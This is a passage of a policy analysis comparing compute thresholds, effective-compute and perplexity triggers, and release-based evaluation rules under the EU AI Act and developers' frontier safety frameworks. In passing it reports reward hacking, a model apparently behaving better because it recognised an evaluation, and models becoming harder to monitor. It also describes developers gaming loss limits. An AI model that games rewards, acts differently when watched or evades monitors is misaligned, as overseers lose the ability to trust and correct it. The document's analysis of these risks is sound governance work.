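| Reference case, last assessed model | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | Over | Over |
| Reference case, new model | 5×10^26 | 5×10^27 | Over | Over |
| Small developer, old architecture | 8×10^24 | 8×10^24 | Under | Under |
| Small developer, new architecture | 8×10^24 | 8×10^25 | Under | Under |

In the reference case, the developer is above every compute threshold both before and after the jump, so the jump triggers nothing new. The developer must still notify the Commission about the second model, because each large pre-training run counts as the start of a new model. The notification must state the training compute and how it was estimated, but the compute is 5.0×10^26 FLOP for both models, so the Commission could not tell from this that the second needs an earlier or closer look. The developer must still assess the model, and how well it does so depends mostly on the EU's Code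 of Practice and the developer's own framework. In California and New York, too, the developer keeps following its existing framework, so it tests the model during the training run only if some other trigger requires it.

The small developer's case is worse in one respect, since no systemic-risk duties apply to it automatically. An older model with the same performance would have used 8×10^25 FLOP, eight times the EU's limit, and its developer would have had to evaluate it for systemic risks. The new model uses a tenth of that compute, which puts it under the limit. The older model would also have been below the American thresholds, so the efficiency gain makes no difference there.

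Another 2×10^24 FLOP of post-training would bring the small developer's model to the 10^25 threshold. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a model reported at 8×10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04×10^25. A developer that wanted to be sure of avoiding the rules would aim lower, and a tenfold efficiency gain would make that possible.

DeepSeek-V3 came close to being a real example of this. The Commission's two formulas put its training compute at roughly 3×10^24 to 5×10^24 FLOP, under the EU threshold of 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B performed no better, but the same formulas put its training compute at roughly 4×10^25 to 6×10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold.

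If efficiency rises by a factor of g, a threshold of T FLOP lets through models that perform as well as older ones trained with up to g × T FLOP. After a tenfold gain, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would correspond to the level of capability that the American thresholds of 10^26 FLOP marked before the gain. The Commission would have to lower the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP to keep it at the same level of capability.

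### Who gets a dangerous capability first

How much the small developer matters depends on who else has the same capability by then. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including those with the most compute, gets more out of the compute it already has. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and others follow as the cost falls.

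Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10^27 FLOP with the old architecture, and so 10^26 with the new one. The large developer in the reference case reaches 10^26 FLOP on day 18 of its 90-day run. The small developer, with 8×10^24 FLOP, is short by a factor of 12.5. Closing that gap through further efficiency gains alone would take about three years at Tadepalli's pooled estimate, or a little over one year at Epoch AI's best guess. The small developer would then have the capability while still under the EU threshold.

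This order of events gives some support to compute thresholds. The first model with a new dangerous capability is likely to come from a developer that the law already covers, and what that developer learns can serve as a warning for everyone else. Pilz and his co-authors therefore want the largest developers to evaluate their models for emerging risks and share what they find. They expect the capability to spread, so they want governments to use the time before it does to prepare defences.

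Even if only the small developer had the new architecture, it would not easily overtake a rival with 5×10^26 FLOP, because it would need a gain of more than 62-fold. Among past gains with usable estimates, only the highest estimates for the transformer and for reasoning training are that large. The small developer's model could still do harm if it came second. The leader may have put strong safeguards around the capability, while the small developer may release its model for anyone to download without having tested for that capability.

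Pilz and his co-authors count cheaper hardware as a form of efficiency, but its effect under a fixed compute threshold differs from that of better architectures. As chips get cheaper, a small developer buys more operations and eventually crosses the threshold. Better architectures reduce the number of operations the developer needs, so it may never cross.

### The dispute over compute as a filter

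Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, so a number fixed in law is likely to miss the models that matter. Small models keep overtaking much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed the previous year's Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Falcon used only about five times as much training compute, because Llama was trained on much more text. Hooker also points to the gains from post-training and tools.

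Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. Evaluations would then determine what safeguards each of those models needs. Heim and Koessler think compute is a better first filter than the alternatives because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Capability tests would be a better guide to risk, but somebody would have to run them on every model, including thousands that are obviously harmless.

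I think Heim and Koessler are right about what a filter is for. Their argument works well for the large developer in the reference case, which stays inside the filter throughout, but not for the small one. A filter can let in harmless models, since an examination will clear them, but no later step catches a dangerous model it has left out. Hooker's examples are mostly of dangerous models being left out.

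Hooker's remedies would only partly help with a sudden jump in efficiency. One is to replace the fixed threshold with a moving one, such as a percentile of the compute used for recent models. This keeps the threshold current as developers train with more compute, but it doesn't help with a model that becomes more capable without using more compute. Another is to combine compute with other measures of risk in an index, which could respond to a jump if it included test results.

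Later work has mostly tried to repair the thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts much of the criticism and examines ways to raise capability while staying under a threshold, including fine-tuning, reusing an existing model and using more compute on each answer. It still favours keeping the thresholds because they are an easy way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose regular reviews so that regulators can adjust the threshold. Regular reviews suit gradual progress, but a jump can start and finish within one 90-day training run.

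Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes measuring capability directly. It would combine a model's scores on several benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and a set of graduate-level science questions, into a single measure of general capability, and compare the result with that of a reference model chosen by the regulator. This measure would detect the small developer's jump in capability, but the developer would have to run the benchmarks, which it can do only once it has a model to test.

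### Revising the line, or going around it

The EU has more flexibility to respond than the American states. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, or add benchmarks to it, by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require a new law. Article 51 names algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but put work on the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside.

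It is unclear whether a review should raise or lower the threshold. If the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, better efficiency is a reason to lower it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission's guidelines state that this level is not fixed. When the most advanced models become more capable, that definition is a reason to raise the threshold. Models that were alarming two years earlier could then drop out of the presumption while remaining just as dangerous.

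The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as one with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the start of the list of criteria, which covers the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the compute. Later criteria include results on capability tests, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. Designation requires no minimum amount of compute, so it is the only part of the three laws that could reach the small developer after a jump in efficiency.

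Whether it would is less certain. Article 51 requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the small developer's model is well behind the large developer's. Under Recital 111, however, the comparison is with the models that the compute threshold captures, and on that broader reading the small developer's model easily qualifies.

The Commission also has to find out about the model. Until it adopts a delegated act that adds other criteria, a developer has to notify it only if the model meets the compute threshold, however capable the model is. The Commission has had the power to demand access to models since August 2026, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. It would probably notice a small developer's model after release, from published scores or heavy use. The developer's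 extra duties would begin only when the Commission informed it of the decision, and if the model was already available for download, nobody could take back the copies.

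## Triggers set in effective compute or prediction loss

Effective compute is the training compute an older baseline method would have needed to match a model's performance. It rises when training methods improve, which addresses the main weakness of raw compute as a trigger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included an effective-compute trigger in their first frameworks, and all three later dropped it. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a simpler, related trigger based only on how well a model predicts text.

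### How to calculate effective compute

The developer first trains several models with the old method, using different amounts of compute C. It measures their losses on a fixed body of text that none of them saw in training, and fits a curve:

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

L∞ is the minimum any model can reach, the other term is the reducible loss, and a and b are constants that come from the fit. The developer then measures the new model's loss on the same text, L_new, and solves for the compute at which the old method would reach it:

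C_eff = (a / (L_new − L∞))^(1/b)

Dividing C_eff by the compute of the last assessed model gives K, the rise in effective compute. If the last assessed model lies on the curve, this is the same as comparing the reducible losses of the two models:

K = (R_old / R_new)^(1/b)

Suppose b is 0.05 and the last assessed model has a loss of 2.00, of which 1.60 is irreducible and 0.40 reducible. A fourfold rise in effective compute lowers the reducible loss to about 0.373, and a tenfold rise lowers it to about 0.357. The tenfold rise therefore lowers the total loss by about 0.043, or 2%.

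Because 1/b is 20, the formula raises the ratio of the two losses to the 20th power, which magnifies small errors. An error of up to 0.005 in the measured loss can make a true fourfold rise look like anything from 3.1-fold to 5.2-fold. In the reference case, a fourfold trigger should go off on day 36 of the 90-day run, but this error could move it to anywhere from day 28 to day 47.

An error in b can matter more. If the true value were 0.04, the drop from 0.400 to 0.357 would mean a rise of nearly 18-fold, and if it were 0.06, a rise of about 7-fold. The developer also has to extend the old curve to ten times the compute of any model it has trained with the old method. All these estimates are above four, so a tenfold jump would set off the trigger despite errors of this size. If the true gain were three- or fivefold, such errors might put the estimate on the wrong side of the fourfold threshold.

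### What breaks the measure

Changing the tokenizer can cause a larger error in estimated effective compute than imprecise measurement does. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads, and developers usually report the average loss per token. Suppose a new tokenizer splits the same text into 2% more tokens. A model that predicts the text exactly as well as before now has a loss of 1.96 per token instead of 2.00, which the formula converts into a nearly eightfold rise in effective compute. The opposite change is more dangerous because it can hide a real gain. With 2% fewer tokens, the new model in the reference case would have a loss of almost 2.00, and its tenfold gain would look like a 1.2-fold gain. Developers can avoid both errors by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

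A change in training data also makes the estimate depend on which text the developer chose for the test. If the new model trained on more computer code than the old one, for example, its loss will fall further on code than on other text. Developers often change the architecture and the data together, and then they can't tell from a single loss figure how much each contributed.

Early measurements can also understate an architecture's advantage if that advantage grows with scale. If the architecture's b is 30% larger than the baseline's, a tenfold gain at full size would be only 2.5-fold in a trial run with a hundredth of the compute. A developer that relied on the trial would not expect to reach a fourfold trigger. Measurements during the full run would correct this, but the new model would take longer to pull ahead, so the trigger would go off on about day 44 instead of day 36.

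The formula also leaves out everything that happens after the main training run. Reasoning training does not change the base model's loss, so o1 would not have set off an effective-compute trigger based on that loss.

Finally, loss is an average over a large amount of text, little of which is about building weapons or breaking into networks. A model could get much better at finding software flaws while its average loss barely changes, or predict novels and news articles better without becoming more dangerous. Measuring loss on more relevant text helps, but predicting a passage about laboratory technique is still a different task from coaching someone through the work.

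### The triggers that developers adopted and dropped

OpenAI's first framework, a December 2023 beta, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run evaluations at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic used a fourfold rise. The table applies these multiples to the reference case and the invented loss curve.

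| Trigger | Reducible loss at that point | Day it goes off in the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, twofold | 0.386 | 18 |
| Anthropic, fourfold | 0.373 | 36 |
| Google DeepMind, sixfold | 0.366 | 54 |
| Any raw-compute multiple above 1 | Not applicable | Never |

All three triggers would have caught the jump before the end of the run, provided the developer kept measuring loss as training went on.

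Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a quick preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a full one. A model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which the policy defined as a fourfold or greater rise in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could order a full assessment in other cases. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

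Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during the main training run, on a weighted mix of data sets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. The mix was meant to address the weak link between average loss and dangerous skills. The company wanted to finish the full assessment within about a month of the trigger, which in the reference case would be around day 66. By then, the model's effective compute would have risen more than sevenfold.

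The policy also used effective compute to decide when to pause training. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would pause the training of any other model that became equally capable, which it defined as an effective-compute ratio of 1. In the reference case, the new model would reach that ratio on day 9.

Google DeepMind left the sixfold figure out of its second framework in February 2025, and OpenAI removed its twofold trigger that April. Anthropic kept its trigger the longest. It was still in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, and the company dropped it later.

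The wording of version 2.2 suggests why the trigger did not last. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and warned that it might replace effective compute with a similar metric. It had no way to quantify gains from fine-tuning and better prompting, so it counted them in months. This limitation mattered more as developers shifted their efforts to post-training. From GPT-4o to o3, for example, effective compute calculated from the base model's loss would have barely changed, while OpenAI's models improved substantially.

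OpenAI's change also removed the only one of these triggers that referred directly to new methods. A "major algorithmic breakthrough" could have prompted an evaluation without any curve fitting, perhaps before the full training run began. But someone at the company had to decide what counted as major, and they might not have counted an architecture that showed a 2.5-fold gain in trials.

### Why loss returned in late 2026

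Developers came back to loss partly because raw compute had become a worse guide to capability. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the disclosure. It also reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, predicts a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

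The disclosure weakens the case for using compute thresholds as a first filter, because most of these models fall below the threshold in California and New York. Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, since June 2026. The disclosure also casts doubt on whether compute still explains most of frontier performance, as Mertens and colleagues found.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a different measure on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is loss on a different scale. If a model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens, also called the log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of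 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The proposal is based on the idea that a model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because predictable text takes less space to store. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to compress better, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. On this view, perplexity sums up broad ability in one number. It saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and a drop in it may be a sign of new abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

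### The 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which are the models produced by the main training run before any post-training, going back to GPT-3.5. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the figures cover 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

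It isn't clear how much of this is an efficiency jump. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its main training runs for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it put two years of accumulated research into one model and could use computing power that it had been unable to use well. If this is right, one model made a large gain without any sudden discovery. The effect on a developer's safety team is much the same, since the model still improves by far more than the recent trend would suggest.

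Part of the fall could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the published figures may not correct for this, but that change came too early to explain the fall in 2026. Mowshowitz also reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact. He doubts that it is, but OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of test text is small.

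A rough calculation gives another reason for caution about converting log-perplexity into effective compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, and its log-perplexity was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. If every tenfold rise in effective compute lowered log-perplexity by 0.028, the fall of 0.143 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, would represent an enormous gain, more than 100,000-fold in two and a half years. More likely, the conversion is unreliable, perhaps because the newer models trained on text that more closely resembles OpenAI's code.

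Cotra and Denain found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability that Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, so a better base model doesn't always lead to a proportionally better finished one. The Swedish site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), stresses that this is a hypothesis from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

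### Common limits and the reference case

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross each one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. The proposal calls for developers to have shared norms for evaluating models at that level by the time anyone first uses them.

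OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. The company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the pace since February 2026, compared with almost a year and a half at the earlier pace.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave the idea OpenAI's backing in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

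In the reference case, with the invented loss curve, log-perplexity would fall by 0.043 and perplexity by about 4%. The developer could observe this drop if it kept the tokenizer and test text the same. From day 9 onward, the new model would predict text better than any model the developer had assessed. The advantage over effective compute is that the developer would need only two measurements on the same text. It would not need a curve for the old architecture and could skip the step that magnifies errors.

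A fixed limit could still miss the jump. At roughly 0.028 per tenfold rise, a tenfold gain over GPT-6.2 Astra would lower log-perplexity from 0.761 to about 0.73, which is still above the window that worries Pachocki. The model would be much more capable than the last one without reaching the limit. To ensure that the jump prompts a full assessment, developers would also need a trigger based on the size of the change, such as a fall of at least 0.02 since the last assessed model. This threshold would be easy to compute, but someone would have to choose it without knowing which abilities appear at which loss.

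Comparing developers is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit on loss per token. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest that a third party could fairly easily build a shared data set for testing every company's models. They also list the weaknesses Pachocki admits: perplexity is hard to compare across developers, it doesn't correspond to any particular test of danger, it leaves out advances made after the main training run, and nobody knows how low it can go.

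### Kaplan's reply

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan agrees that developers need shared measures and must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it can help forecast how strong a model will be, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

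The most serious problem is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The figures below, which 机器之心 took from the charts, compare loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies measure loss differently, so it can be compared only within each company.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
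| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which is 12 points more capable. This is strong evidence against using loss as the only trigger, but weaker evidence against using it to detect a new architecture, because a better architecture usually lowers the base model's loss. Anthropic's newest internal model improved on Fable 5.2 in both columns.

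Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. They could change how they reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) near the end of training, add other training goals, or use training text whose format differs from the test text. These changes need not weaken the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by reporting a high one. Lowering a model's score on a capability index is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about it.

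Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter "Z". It could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any ordinary text that contains one. Auditors would notice that trick and could bring out the hidden ability with a little extra training. Subtler cases are harder to judge, since a developer might have good technical reasons to change its tokenizer or train a model to predict several tokens at once. Even an honest change of architecture could make the new model's loss impossible to compare with the old model's, if the new design doesn't predict text one token at a time.

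The third drawback is that developers who could not improve their base models would put more reinforcement learning into smaller ones, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high reward by unwanted means. Kaplan supports the argument with automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Scores fell steadily as model size increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

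Those audits only weakly support such a broad claim. They cover four models from one company, and 机器之心 notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test. OpenAI, by contrast, is mainly worried because its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as their loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects better base models to make better monitors too.

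Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures, including capability indexes for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination is more useful than any single number when capability jumps without an increase in compute, because a fall in loss can reveal a better architecture partway through the main training run, and tests of the finished model can show what post-training has added.

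A strict limit on loss might make a jump more likely. Larsen and colleagues point out that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from using them fully. If the limit rose, or one company broke it, several years of gains could go into a single model. They still support the proposal because it would give more time, but they would prefer to limit research into better training methods too.

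## Triggers tied to releases and to measured changes in a model

After Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic dropped effective compute as a trigger, their remaining rules depended mainly on releases and on evidence that a model had become more capable. These rules apply however a model gained its abilities, so they cover gains from a better architecture as well as from a bigger training run. Their weakness is that they can take effect late. Release comes at the end of development, when staff may already have used the model for months, and the developer usually decides for itself whether an earlier change is large enough to trigger the rules.

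### Google

Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April 17. Google runs a full assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model outside the company. Testers use "early warning evaluations", each built around a threat such as a cyberattack. They give the model tools and extra computing power to find out what other people could probably do with it.

Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of the same model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes this improvement could materially undermine its case that the model's risks are acceptable.

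Google looks for such improvements with light tests on checkpoints at the end of a post-training run. Testers consider the model's origins, its size, the types of data it handles (such as text or images) and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run short, automated versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the capability thresholds. They always compare the model with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, so a series of small improvements can't go unnoticed just because each one is small.

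A sudden gain in architectural efficiency might leave a model's size and modality unchanged, but it would show up in the benchmark scores. The light test can therefore detect a change that a trigger based on raw compute would miss, though only after post-training. Google also runs its risk process during development "as appropriate", which allows earlier tests but doesn't set a date for them.

Google can skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as access for a few trusted testers. Its governance body must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

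### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It sets three deadlines for publishing an analysis of a model's risks, and the company has to do its testing in time to meet them.

- Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report. It covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and includes capability tests for each.
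- When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis.
- When it determines that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This rule covers only two kinds of risk: misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and the automation of research.

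The 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. The rule also leaves out help with biological and chemical weapons. This omission is reasonable as long as only staff can use the model, but it matters if somebody steals the model.

Under one somewhat firmer criterion, the regular reports must include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, because the company automatically counts such a model as significantly riskier. But a Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so it can omit a model that enters internal use the day after that date. The next report may come six months after publication, so the model could be in use for up to seven months before a regular report covers it. Anthropic must then discuss whether its decision to deploy the model internally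 still appears reasonable.

The company does more than these deadlines require. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on a review that takes place before internal deployment. It also lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities and behavioural tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

The rule about public deployment may now rarely apply. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. As long as Anthropic doesn't release its stronger internal model, only the 30-day rule and the regular Risk Reports can require it to publish an analysis.

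### OpenAI

OpenAI's latest published *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from April of that year. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would bring together safeguards for training and deployment. By early December, it had not published the new version.

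Version 2 applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it or download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network)
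- a minor update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability

Each of these leads to light tests before deployment. OpenAI calls them scalable evaluations and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. A release therefore does not automatically lead to a deep dive, which is the nearest equivalent to a full assessment under OpenAI's rules.

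OpenAI adopted this arrangement partly because it was releasing models more often. It said that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm", so it needed tests it could run frequently, with periodic deeper studies to check them. OpenAI was describing post-training, but the same argument applies to a new architecture.

OpenAI's rules also call for testing a checkpoint during development if the company's forecasts and threat analysis suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. This matters because a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development. But a forecast is likely to miss a sudden jump. With Astra, OpenAI did find the danger before release, through internal tests of an unfinished product.

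OpenAI has since proposed an earlier check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company describes its proposals as initial guidelines and is working on a framework to codify them. This check could catch a more capable base model before reinforcement learning improves it further, but it would come after the main training run.

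### The EU Code of Practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published the final Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. An earlier draft suggested assessing a model at milestones such as every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, which was close to the rules OpenAI and Anthropic had used.

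The final text does not set a multiple. Signatories must carry out "lighter-touch model evaluations" throughout a model's life "at appropriate trigger points", which they define themselves in terms of, for example, "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model, and affordances are the tools and permissions it has. Signatories must describe and justify their choice of trigger points in their frameworks.

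If the light tests give cause for concern, signatories must test more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment. They must always complete a full assessment before placing a model on the EU market. They must repeat it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for instance because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities.

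The change made the rule more adaptable. A trigger based on a multiple of effective compute, measured from the base model's loss, would have missed reasoning training, but a trigger at the end of each post-training stage would catch it. However, the draft at least included a suggested number, while the final text lets each developer decide what timing is "appropriate".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, shows how loosely a developer can define trigger points. Its examples are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed, neither of which is a fixed point in training. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed or if it plans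 to release a more capable model within a month. The framework covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from evading oversight.

### Other developers

METR lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the common elements of developers' policies, but the triggers differ. Microsoft's February 2025 framework calls for light tests during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. These tests cover general skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. A model that does well enough gets a deeper assessment. Amazon's framework from the same month calls for tests during training, before deployment and before any major update that could meaningfully improve a deployed model.

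Magic, a small company that develops coding models, instead set a numerical threshold in its 2024 policy. If a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, Magic would have to set up a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities. An outsider with access to the model could check that score. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated once every new model exceeds it, because it can then no longer distinguish a sudden jump from ordinary progress.

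### When testing would start in the reference case

To compare these rules, suppose the developer in the reference case finishes the main training run on day 90 and post-training on day 120. Its staff then start using the new model as an agent, and the developer releases it on day 180. A full assessment takes 30 days.

| Rule | Deadline | Can internal use come first? | What the developer has to judge |
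|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Full assessment by day 180 | Yes | Whether the release is risky enough to need an assessment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Published analysis on day 180, or within 30 days of finding that the internal model is much riskier | Yes | Whether the model is "significantly more capable" or its risks "significantly exceed" earlier ones |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Light tests by day 120 if the internal agent is covered, otherwise by day 180 | Only if the agent is not covered | Whether the increase in capability is "substantial" |
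| EU Code, final text | Full assessment by day 180, with light tests at points the developer has chosen | Yes | Which trigger points are "appropriate" |
| EU Code, milestone in the earlier draft | Assessment between day 18 and day 36 | No | How to measure effective compute |

To release the model on day 180, a developer following Google's rule would have to start the full assessment by day 150. By then, 141 days would have passed since the model became more capable than anything the developer had assessed, and staff would have been using it for a month. As written, OpenAI's rule applies the earliest of the three developers' rules, because it covers important internal agents. But it guarantees only light tests, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether it applies in unclear cases.

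Under the final EU Code, whether a trigger catches the jump depends on details that developers can choose. Suppose a developer bases its trigger on training compute. If it runs a light test after each quarter of the planned run, the first test would fall between days 22 and 23, when the new model is already about 2.5 times ahead of the old one in effective compute. If it instead waits for training compute to exceed the last model's by some multiple, the test never happens.

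A tenfold gain would probably remove most doubt about whether words like "significantly" apply. Reasoning training brought a gain of about that size, and o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index that Kaplan published. A developer that had run ordinary benchmarks would struggle to argue that such a model was not significantly more capable. With a two- or threefold gain, it might plausibly argue this. In the reference case, the bigger problem is therefore that the rules allow the developer to wait.

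If the developer never releases the model, the deadlines tied to release never apply. Under Google's rule, for example, the developer could use the model for its own research indefinitely without having to run a full assessment at any particular time.

### The gap between internal use and release

Testing before release makes sense for misuse by the public, since customers cannot use a model to plan an attack until they have access to it. Accordingly, if a model has reached a threshold for misuse, Google requires safeguards such as monitoring and safety training only before external deployment. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires these safeguards before high-risk internal deployment.

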